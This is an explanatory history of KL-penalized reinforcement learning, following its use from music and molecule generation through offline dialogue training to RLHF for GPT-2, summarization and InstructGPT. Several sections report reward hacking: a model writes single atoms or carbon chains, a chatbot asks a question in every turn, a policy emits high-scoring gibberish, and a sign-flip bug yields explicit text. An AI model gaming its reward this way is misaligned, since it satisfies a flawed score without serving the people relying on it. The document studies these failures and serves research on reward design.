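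G-learning's low rating is weak evidence that the penalty kept the policy too close to the reference. Jaques and colleagues described its melodies as energetic and chaotic, with repeated notes. They suggested that G-learning repeats notes because its policy multiplies in the probabilities of the Note RNN, which gives repeated notes high probability. But the optimal policy for Ψ-learning contains the same factor, so the result suggests that the G-network learned the correction poorly.

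### Molecules and exploited rewards

The method needs only a trained sequence model and a score, so the researchers also tried it on chemistry. SMILES notation represents a molecule as a string of characters. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1, where each C or c is a carbon atom, N is a nitrogen atom and the two 1s mark where a ring closes. An RNN learned to write such strings one character at a time, but only about a third of its output described valid molecules.

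The reward combined validity with three properties that a chemistry program can calculate: the molecule's preference for an oily solvent over water (logP), its ease of synthesis, and its estimated drug-likeness. It also included a penalty for unrealistically large carbon rings.

The model learned to exploit this reward by writing the single character N or a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues therefore added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had more consecutive carbon atoms, than any in the training data. They needed these manual penalties even though the objective already included the reference.

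A log-probability term only partly discourages these outputs. A very short string can have a fairly high total log probability because it contains few characters, even if molecules that small are rare. In a long carbon chain, each additional C may be reasonably likely given the characters before it.

For the final run, the researchers set β to 2.85 and the discount factor to 0.95, both much higher than for music.

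| Measure | RNN trained on data | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Average logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Average drug-likeness | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Average synthesis penalty | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Average ring penalty | −0.096 | −0.001 |

The tuned model produced valid strings slightly more often, and its molecules were easier to synthesize. Drug-likeness fell sharply, even though it was part of the reward. The model favored simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which are more likely to be valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis. Jaques and colleagues suggested giving drug-likeness more weight and adding more chemical knowledge to the reward. Both changes would require more of the manual work that the data term was supposed to reduce.

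It is also unclear which algorithm produced these results. According to the text, the researchers used Ψ-learning, but the table labels the model Q. If they used Q-learning, the missing entropy term could help explain the simple molecules. Otherwise, the cause must be something else, such as the reward or the quality of the reference.

### A direct test of the entropy term

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took over the idea of a frozen reference but criticized the earlier method's dependence on hand-written rules and its unrealistically simple molecules. Their alternative trains the policy directly, without estimating action values. If S(y) is the score of a complete string y, the method minimizes the average of

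[ log π₀(y) + σS(y) − log π(y) ]²

over strings that the current policy generates. The first two terms are the logarithm of the exponentially tilted distribution before normalization, with β = 1/σ.

Minimizing this square amounts to KL control. If one treats the generated strings as fixed and differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters, the average gradient is

−2 E_π[ ( log π₀ + σS − log π ) ∇log π ].

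This is −2 times the gradient of E_π[σS] − KL(π‖π₀), so each step that lowers the square raises the KL-control objective. The missing normalizing constant has no effect on average, because E_π[∇log π] is zero.

Olivecrona and colleagues trained their reference on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of compounds with known biological effects. The network had three layers of 1,024 units, and 94% of the strings it generated were valid before any reinforcement learning. The much smaller network in *Sequence Tutor* reached only 35.8% after reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that improving a learned reference can raise validity more than adding a reward for it.

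In their first experiment, they tried to generate molecules without sulfur. A valid string scored 1 without sulfur and −1 with it, and an invalid string scored 0. They compared their method with two versions of a standard policy-gradient algorithm, one with the score alone as its reward and the other with the score plus log π₀, again without an entropy term. The table gives averages over three runs.

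| Model | Without sulfur | Molecular weight | Rotatable bonds | Aromatic rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 66% | 371 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Score only | 98% | 585 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Score plus log π₀ | 92% | 232 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| KL control | 98% | 367 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Trained on the score alone, the policy learned to write long carbon chains, which never contain sulfur. Adding log π₀ prevented this but led to small, simple molecules. KL control removed nearly all the sulfur and left the other properties almost unchanged. At σ = 2, exact exponential tilting would raise the share of sulfur-free molecules from 66% to about 99%, close to the observed 98%.

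The small molecules result from rewarding log π₀ without an entropy term. Every character adds a negative number to a string's log probability, so the most probable strings tend to be short. Larger molecules are individually less likely, but they are so numerous that they make up most of the reference model's output. An entropy term would reward this variety.

This experiment is stronger evidence for the entropy term than the music study, in which Q and Ψ performed alike. A melody's steps follow the beat, so the network gains less by stopping early than it does with molecules. The molecule comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the policy-gradient versions used a learning rate one fifth as high. Olivecrona and colleagues also reported that adding an entropy bonus to the version with log π₀ made it worse at producing valid molecules. However, an entropy bonus gives KL control only if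 its weight equals that of log π₀, and a heavier bonus favors random characters.

### Molecules missing from the reference's training data

Another experiment tested how far a reward can shift the policy toward molecules the reference rarely produces. Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, with σ = 15. The policy began to generate celecoxib itself after 100 training steps and produced mostly that molecule after 200.

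They then removed celecoxib and 1,803 similar molecules from the data and trained a new reference. The log probability of celecoxib fell from −12.7 to −19.2, making it about 700 times less likely. The policy still found the drug after 400 steps. After 1,000 steps, about a third of its output was celecoxib and another third was a closely related molecule with one fewer methyl group.

Exponential tilting predicts this even split. Celecoxib had a reference log probability of −19.2 and a score of 1, so its tilted log weight was −19.2 + 15 = −4.2. The relative had a reference log probability of −15.2 and a score of 0.74, so its tilted log weight was −15.2 + 15 × 0.74 = −4.1. The relative's higher reference probability almost exactly offset celecoxib's higher score.

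In the last experiment, Olivecrona and colleagues looked for molecules that act on the dopamine receptor DRD2, a more realistic goal for drug design. The score came from a classifier they had trained on known active and inactive molecules. They again trained one reference on the full data and another without the known active molecules. Tuning raised the share of molecules classified as active from 3% to 97% with the full reference, and from 2% to 96% with the reduced one.

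The choice of reference mattered more for rediscovering molecules that were confirmed active in laboratory tests but absent from the classifier's training data. Before tuning, the full reference produced these about three times as often as the reduced one, at 0.17 compared with 0.05 per thousand strings. After tuning with the reward, the rates rose to 40.2 and 15.0 per thousand. The full reference still produced them more often, as the tilting formula would suggest for molecules with similar scores.

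The 96% and 97% figures measure agreement with the classifier, not activity in a laboratory. Olivecrona and colleagues noted that the new molecules' real activity depends on the classifier's accuracy, and they recommended training such classifiers on a wide range of chemical structures. *Multiple-objective Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design and Identification (2019)* kept the trained reference and tuned copy but used several objectives at once, so its results depend on the accuracy of more than one score.

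## 2019–2020: Dialogue models trained on recorded conversations

The networks of 2016 and 2017 could learn from their own fresh output because a program can score a melody or a molecule as soon as it is written. A chatbot's replies have to be judged by how people react, and those reactions are slow and expensive to collect. A chatbot that learns directly from the public may also pick up abusive language. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) therefore trained dialogue models on recorded conversations and tested them before release. It kept the KL penalty toward a pretrained network, with the new justification that value estimates are unreliable for text unlike anything in the recordings.

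### Extrapolation error

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without letting it try actions itself. Q-learning can learn from such data because its update does not depend on who chose the actions. The recording supplies the reward and the next state, but the update also takes a maximum over the network's values for every action available in that next state, including actions that nobody took there. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. If the value of an untried action is much too high, the maximum selects it, and the update carries the error into the value of the preceding action.

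They gave three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action. If outcomes are random, the data may include too few examples to show how often each occurs. Even with enough examples, training concentrates on actions that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy prefers.

A policy that can act corrects such errors by trying the overvalued action and receiving a lower reward than predicted, but an offline policy never gets this correction.

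Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps, but only one chose the actions. The other did worse in every trial. In another test, all the data came from a trained expert. Expert data contain few bad actions, so they offer little evidence that those actions are bad. The offline agent soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn.

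The problem could be worse for text. Suppose every action is worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With 8 actions, a typical number for a video game, the largest estimate averages about 1.4. With 20,000, the vocabulary size of the dialogue models, it averages about 4.0. A real network's errors are not independent, but with a large vocabulary the maximum is still taken over many more of them.

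### Sampling candidates from the data

To avoid extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). BCQ trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. It then draws several candidate actions from this network, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data when it uses a single unadjusted candidate, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the allowed size of the adjustments grow without limit.

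Relative entropy and trust-region methods keep each new policy close to the last one. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) instead keeps the policy close to some mixture of the policies that collected the data.

For deterministic environments with one stored value per state-action pair, they proved that a policy limited to recorded actions can be evaluated without extrapolation error. From any recorded state, the best such policy also does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. This guarantee doesn't apply to conversation, because the person's answer isn't deterministic, even though adding a token to a reply is, and a conversation soon reaches a state that no recording contains.

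### The parts of Way Off-Policy learning

Jaques and colleagues combined four techniques, the first of which is a KL penalty. The penalty's reference is a language model trained on a much larger set of conversations than the recordings used for reinforcement learning. They used the KL-control objective from *Sequence Tutor*, with β = 2, and argued that its log π₀ term favors realistic text, which is likely to resemble the data.

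For the question about the length of the Nile, suppose the value network estimates the nonsensical answer "About soup" at 5 points, although no grader scored it. The other answers keep their correct values of 0, 1 and 2. Plain Q-learning always chooses "About soup". If the reference probability of that answer is one in a million, KL control with β = 1 chooses it with a probability of about 0.00007.

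The penalty offers much less protection when an unrecorded answer is plausible. Suppose the recordings contain no score for "About 7000", and the network estimates its value at 5 instead of 1. The answer has a reference probability of 0.2, so the tilted policy gives it 95% of the time. An answer can have a high reference probability because people might well say it, even if the recordings contain too little data to estimate its value accurately.

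The second technique, also from *Sequence Tutor*, is the soft backup of Ψ-learning. It replaces the maximum over next tokens with a soft maximum weighted by the reference. In the example of 20,000 equally good tokens, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, errors of the same size would raise the soft backup by about 0.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the maximum.

The third technique uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Repeating a prediction with different parts switched off gives a range of estimates, which tends to be wider where the network has seen little data. The method makes five estimates of future reward and uses the lowest, which tends to reduce the value of a reply more when the data covers it poorly. The lowest of five estimates averages 0.12 below their mean when their standard deviation is 0.1, and 1.16 below when it is 1. An earlier method used the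 lower estimate from two separate networks, which needs more memory. It was also unclear how to make the two networks independent when both had to start from the same language model.

The recordings came from more than 40 dialogue models, and the last technique uses a weighted average of those models' next-token probabilities as the reference. The weights can reflect each model's quality or its share of the data. Weighting by share brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the recordings, which is needed to protect against extrapolation error.

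### A reference outside the policy

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues adapted BCQ to text. Their version draws candidate tokens from the pretrained model and selects the one with the highest estimated value. It uses the same strong reference and dropout estimates as their own method. The reference determines which tokens become candidates but does not affect the choice among them.

Suppose an unsuitable token has a reference probability of 1% and the highest estimated value. If the method draws ten candidates, it will draw and select this token about 10% of the time. If every step had such a token, a 20-token reply would contain at least one with a probability of 87%, compared with 18% for text sampled from the reference. KL control directly penalizes a token for its low reference probability. At β = 2, the unsuitable token's estimated value would have to be 7.8 points higher than that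 of a token with a reference probability of 50% for the two to be equally likely.

### The 2019 study

Over several months, Jaques and colleagues collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies on a public website. The models were recurrent networks trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Most of the rewards came from the user's next message:

- positive sentiment, and a change from negative to positive sentiment
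- longer messages and longer conversations
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha"
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the model's reply

The model also earned half a point for using a question word and half a point for a question mark. The total reward was a weighted sum of the components, with similar weights.

Ninety Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the trained models and gave 718 ratings. They scored each model from 1 to 7 on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 35. Elicited reward combines every measure except questions, in standard deviations from the average.

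| Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Elicited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ adapted to text | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 | −0.050 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 | −0.005 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 | 0.005 |
| KL control, Q | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 | 0.004 |
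| KL control, Ψ | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 | 0.061 |
| KL control, Ψ, averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.89 | 14.44 | 0.042 |

As a group, the KL-control models had significantly higher total ratings than the others (p < 0.05). The evidence for the other techniques is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals for the totals are about ±1.6 to ±2.0, so the differences among the three KL-control models are well within the margin of error. The effect of dropout is even less clear, because the five ratings for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, not the published 11.91. If the published total is a misprint, dropout slightly raised the ratings instead of lowering them.

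The adapted BCQ method scored low on fluency but fairly high on diversity. Jaques and colleagues explained that its value network drifted from realistic language, so its estimates for the candidates were unreliable and the replies became nearly random. They also noted that they had left out BCQ's adjustment step, which has no direct equivalent for words.

### Questions and long replies

Without the penalty, the Q-learning model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" The KL-control models wrote more plausible sentences and became more cheerful, polite and supportive, presumably because such replies had drawn positive reactions in the recordings.

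The constant questions exploited a flaw in the reward, which gave credit for question words and question marks even when the question made no sense. More accurate value estimates would not have removed that incentive. Jaques and colleagues also attributed the long replies to reward exploitation, but their formula contains no direct reward for the length of the model's own replies. Extrapolation error may be a better explanation, because if the network overestimates the value of some possible next token, continuing always looks better than stopping.

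The penalty therefore addressed both extrapolation error and a faulty reward, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Jaques and colleagues gave both reasons for it, writing that the true reward in dialogue is unknown and that simply maximizing a substitute can make conversations worse. A policy that can test its own replies needs less protection from extrapolation error, but it can still exploit a faulty reward.

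### Comparison with the reference model

The main results compare the trained models only with one another. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues reported that their models elicited more reward than the reference but did not receive better quality ratings. They thought the rewards did not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) later published the reference's scores beside the 2019 results, in an appendix to *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. The reference's total was 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the best trained model, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The reference elicited less reward, however, at −0.05 compared with 0.03.

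If the reference was better than every trained model, any method that stayed closer to it would probably have received higher ratings, and a very high β would have done best by leaving the model almost unchanged. The 2019 study shows that the penalty limited the damage from offline training, but not that the training improved the conversations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still lists the study among the successful applications of offline reinforcement learning. That description fits the study's comparison with other offline methods better than its comparison with the untrained reference.

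### The 2020 study

For the 2020 paper, the researchers collected 46,061 exchanges and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. They also chose the rewards more carefully, comparing 30 possible measures with users' up and down votes on individual replies. They kept eight that agreed with the votes, including two that penalized repetition. They left out conversation length because replies with positive votes did not score higher on it.

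A new group of 80 workers gave 600 ratings after conversations of at least six turns. This time the main table included the reference model, which was a simpler network than the one used in 2019.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Elicited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| BCQ adapted to text | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
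| Q-learning | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| KL control, Q | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL control, Ψ | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

KL control again outperformed the other offline methods (p < 0.005), but the reference model again had the highest ratings. The trained models used about three times as much data as before, and their rewards were chosen for agreement with users' votes. They elicited more positive reactions but were still worse conversation partners overall than the reference model.

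The largest gap was in diversity. All the trained models, including those with KL control, repeated themselves more than the reference did. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the limited data had made the models concentrate on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The entropy term in the KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but it did not fully do so here. The Ψ models also received lower diversity ratings than the Q models in both studies, although the confidence intervals overlap.

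The researchers also trained Ψ models on one reward at a time. All eight had higher totals than the Ψ model trained on the combined reward, but none matched the reference. The best, at 15.48, was trained to avoid repetition, the main fault of the other models. A model trained on users' direct votes scored 14.53. Jaques and colleagues concluded that people voted too rarely to provide a useful signal and that reactions in the text were easier to learn from.

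They still consider the method useful when an application needs a particular behavior, even if users then enjoy the conversation less. For example, a KL-control model trained to write positive messages did so more than a model whose ordinary training included an extra sentiment objective.

### A fairer test of BCQ

The dialogue studies may have underestimated BCQ. Jaques and colleagues thanked Fujimoto for approving their adaptation, but in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues called that adaptation "naïve" and proposed another. Their version excludes every action whose estimated probability in the data is less than 30% of the most likely action's, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value. An excluded action stays excluded however much its value is overestimated, whereas under a penalty a large enough overestimate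 can still make a rare action attractive.

The comparison used nine Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps per game from one partly trained agent. The new version of BCQ beat every other method on all nine. KL control with Ψ-learning often began well, but in most games its value estimates then fell without limit and its performance collapsed. It did well in the two games where its estimates stayed stable.

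The collapse came from values that were too low, whereas Q-learning usually overestimates them. Taking the lowest of five dropout estimates pushes values down at every step, and the discount factor determines how far these errors build up. An error repeated at every step can grow to about 100 times its original size with the discount factor of 0.99 used for the Atari games, but can at most double with the 0.5 used for dialogue. This may explain why the same method was stable for dialogue but not for Atari.

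Fujimoto and colleagues did little tuning. No pretrained model existed for the games, so their reference had to learn from the recordings. KL control therefore lacked the strong reference that was central to the case for using it in dialogue. On most games, BCQ only matched the agent that had produced the data when that agent played without its random exploratory moves, so they described the result as closer to robust imitation. A 30% threshold might also work poorly for open-ended text, because it removes many reasonable but less common words.

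On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, Jaques and colleagues found the reverse. Over 50 runs, their method beat both BCQ and the policy that generated the data. However, they weighted log π₀ five times as heavily as the entropy term, so this version did not optimize the exact KL-control objective.

### Offline training after 2020

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, which applies the reference during text generation instead of training. ILQL estimates the value of the next state from the better recorded tokens, without taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary. It also lowers the values of tokens absent from the data. The reference is now a separate model trained to imitate the same recordings from which the values are learned. To generate text, ILQL exponentially tilts the reference,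 using Q − V as the reward for each token, where Q is the token's estimated value and V is the value of the current state.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which a model asks questions about an image. The model lost a point for every turn in which its conversation did not yet identify the image, and two points whenever the answer was just yes or no. Plain imitation scored −10.85, an adaptation of Jaques's Ψ-learning −10.05 and ILQL −5.57, each with the best settings tried. Snell and colleagues criticized Ψ-learning for using a separate language model during training, which adds another source of error. ILQL avoids this but needs two networks to generate text, and took twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

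Recent work on dialogue has partly moved away from estimating action values. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains a model to imitate recorded conversations, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) learns from expert-led conversations which question to ask next and when to stop, and infers the reward from the same recordings. *REGEN* (2026) still lists three standard remedies: limits on the policy, deliberately low value estimates, and corrections for differences between policies. It describes reusing data from entirely different models as underexplored for large language models, although the 2019 study did this with recurrent networks.

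Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that fixed recordings also lack the model's own mistakes, which are part of the history it must respond to in a real conversation. If the policy departs from the recorded one by the same amount in each turn, their upper bound on the resulting difference in reward grows with H(H + 1)/2, where H is the number of turns. Going from 10 turns to 20 raises this factor from 55 to 210. The bound describes the worst case, but in their experiments models that practiced with a simulated user did better than models trained on fixed histories. Simulators that relied only on a prompt often accepted wrong answers, an error that a policy could learn to exploit. Training the simulator on real human messages improved the results.

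## 2019–2022: The penalty in learning from human preferences

The dialogue models of 2019 inferred approval from what users typed next. That same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people directly which of several texts they preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they trained a reward model on these choices and then trained a language model to score well on it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had been used in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues also adopted the KL penalty to keep the tuned model near the pretrained one, writing "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". By citing *Sequence Tutor* and the study of recorded conversations, they explicitly linked RLHF to KL control.

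### From comparisons to a tuned model

The policy began as a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Two of the four tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

For each prompt x, a labeler read four responses and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single score r(x, y). Ziegler and colleagues trained it to give a high probability to the labeler's choice b, where

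P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)).

If the four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts that the labeler will pick the last one 61% of the time. Only differences between scores matter here, so the researchers could rescale the scores. They set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over responses from the reference, so that a given β has roughly the same effect with different reward models.

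They then trained the policy with PPO on 2 million sampled responses, using the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The average of the penalized reward under the policy π is the KL-control objective. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is a sum over tokens, so each token contributes its own part of the penalty. A sampled token lowers the reward by 1.39β if its probability has risen from 0.1 under the reference to 0.4 under the policy, and raises it by 1.39β if its probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. The average penalty under π is never negative because it is β times a KL divergence.

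The researchers used the pretrained model as the reference but lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.7, the temperature they used for the style tasks, a token 50 times as probable as another becomes about 270 times as probable. For these tasks, they had also trained the model further on books.

### Adjusting β to reach a target

Two training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. After measuring the current divergence, their controller calculates the relative error

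e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 14 nats. The relative error is 0.4, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. At 9 nats the error would be −0.1, and β would fall to 0.099. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, whereas the adaptive version of PPO can double its coefficient after one update. The PPO coefficient also limits the distance from the latest policy, while β controls the distance from the frozen model.

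The KL targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is an average of 0.42 nats per token. At that average, a typical sampled token was about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

A KL target behaves much like the bound in REPS and has the same weakness, since the controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target, even if the reward model has learned little from its labels. For summarization, the researchers instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

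### Three purposes for one term

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it forms part of the task definition. All three reasons have precedents. Ziegler and colleagues cited Jaques and colleagues for the constraint but did not trace each reason to an earlier source.

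The first version of RL Tuner rewarded log π₀ without an entropy bonus, so it favored the single most probable sequence. Subtracting the full log ratio, log(π/π₀), from the reward adds that bonus.

Using the penalty to keep the reward model valid resembles using it to protect against extrapolation error in the dialogue study, where the network overestimated the value of replies absent from the recorded data. In preference learning, the policy trains on new responses that it generates itself, but the reward model that scores them was trained on a limited set of labeled texts and can still err on responses unlike those texts.

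Unlike the dialogue researchers, Ziegler and colleagues could also reduce this risk by collecting more labels. In their "online" runs, labelers judged responses from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This made no clear difference for style. For summarization, labelers preferred the online model about two thirds of the time, although the researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs.

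The last reason is closest to the original argument for *Sequence Tutor*. Labelers had to choose the most "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive" continuation, and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance to the prompt. The pretrained model supplied what the instructions left out, as the Note RNN had done for the rules of counterpoint. This reason does not extend to summarization, where labelers did have to consider whether a summary made sense.

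None of the three is Todorov's reason, that departing from the reference is itself a cost.

### Reward gained for each nat

To see how well training solved the penalized problem, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could compare a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the exponentially tilted reference.

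"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) estimated the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence from the reference model by sampling many continuations from that model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. After 2 million training samples, the trained policies earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

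The estimated curve stops at moderate divergences because larger ones require too many samples. It takes roughly exp(KL) samples from the reference to get one response typical of the optimal policy, which is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. Kappen had the same problem when almost none of his uncontrolled particles passed through the slits.

The researchers also trained the model with no penalty. It answered unrelated prompts with the same string, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, the strings varied a little more but were still gibberish. Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

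These samples separate entropy from closeness to a language model more clearly than the music experiments did, but they don't separate the other two purposes, because the penalty corrects for two faults in the classifier. The classifier was trained on real reviews and was unreliable on gibberish, and its score didn't measure coherence.

### Fluent text with the wrong content

With real labelers, 5,000 comparisons were enough to get good results on the style tasks. People preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness.

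Summarization went less well. The tuned model copied 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news whole from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick sign of accuracy. Copying did help accuracy, since by the researchers' own count 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the untuned model on each task.

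The penalty could do little to prevent this because copied sentences are natural text and the untuned model already copied some of the time, so the policy did not have to move far from it to copy constantly. Training a supervised summarizer before applying RLHF reduced the share of copied sentences to 6% and 30%, but labelers liked those summaries less.

A programming error gave a cruder demonstration. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the error also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training pushed the model toward low-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. Because the instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent unwanted content. The researchers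 were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

### A supervised model as the reference

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit task with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They replaced continuous labeling with large batches, worked closely with the labelers, and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to imitate human-written summaries, and they used a frozen copy of this supervised model as the new reference, π₀.

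Supervised training on human-written summaries makes good summaries more probable from the start, so the reference model needs less correction. It also makes some bad ones more probable, because the model learns to imitate careless summaries along with careful ones, and the reward model then has to distinguish between them.

Stiennon and colleagues kept two of the three reasons for the KL term. They said it acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and prevents collapse to a single kind of output, and that it keeps summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. They did not repeat the coherence argument, presumably because their labelers judged each summary's overall quality.

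A measurement in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" suggests that the reference was no longer a useful judge of quality at this stage. When people compared two summaries written by the RLHF models, they preferred the one with the higher log probability under a supervised model at most 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with people 62% of the time. The comparison covered only summaries from policies already trained with the penalty, so log π₀ may still separate English from gibberish even if it can't rank two competent summaries.

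Readers preferred summaries from the new 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model with different values of β, weakening the penalty at first improved the summaries and then made them worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

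PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that if the two share parameters, early updates to the value function can partly destroy what the pretrained policy has learned. They therefore gave the value function a separate network, which started as a copy of the reward model.

### InstructGPT and the return of the original data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the procedure from summaries to general requests. Its InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model responses per prompt. The frozen reference was again a supervised model, trained on the example answers and some of GPT-3's original training data.

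Ouyang and colleagues gave only one purpose for the penalty, whereas earlier work had given more. They added it at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", that is, to stop the policy from raising its score past the point where doing so benefits people. The penalty still contained an entropy bonus, but they gave no separate reason for it.

They set β to 0.02. Differences in reward were log odds, so a response scoring one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.02, exact tilting would multiply the odds of that response, relative to the other, by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The exact optimum is therefore very far from the reference. In practice the length of training also limits the drift, because a policy may not get near that optimum in 256,000 episodes.

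Researchers chose such values by trial and error. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI project, reports that β was picked "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a divergence the researchers considered reasonable. Most of their runs also used 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues tested the choice more directly by asking people to rate models trained with different coefficients. Ratings were poor at both 0 and 2 and best around 0.01 to 0.02.

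The penalty did not preserve everything. After RLHF, GPT-3 became worse at several standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary next-token training on its original data. Writing κ for the weight of this addition, the objective became

E_π[ r − β log(π/π₀) ] + κ E_data[ log π(x) ], with κ = 27.8.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

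| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF with KL penalty | RLHF with KL penalty and original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
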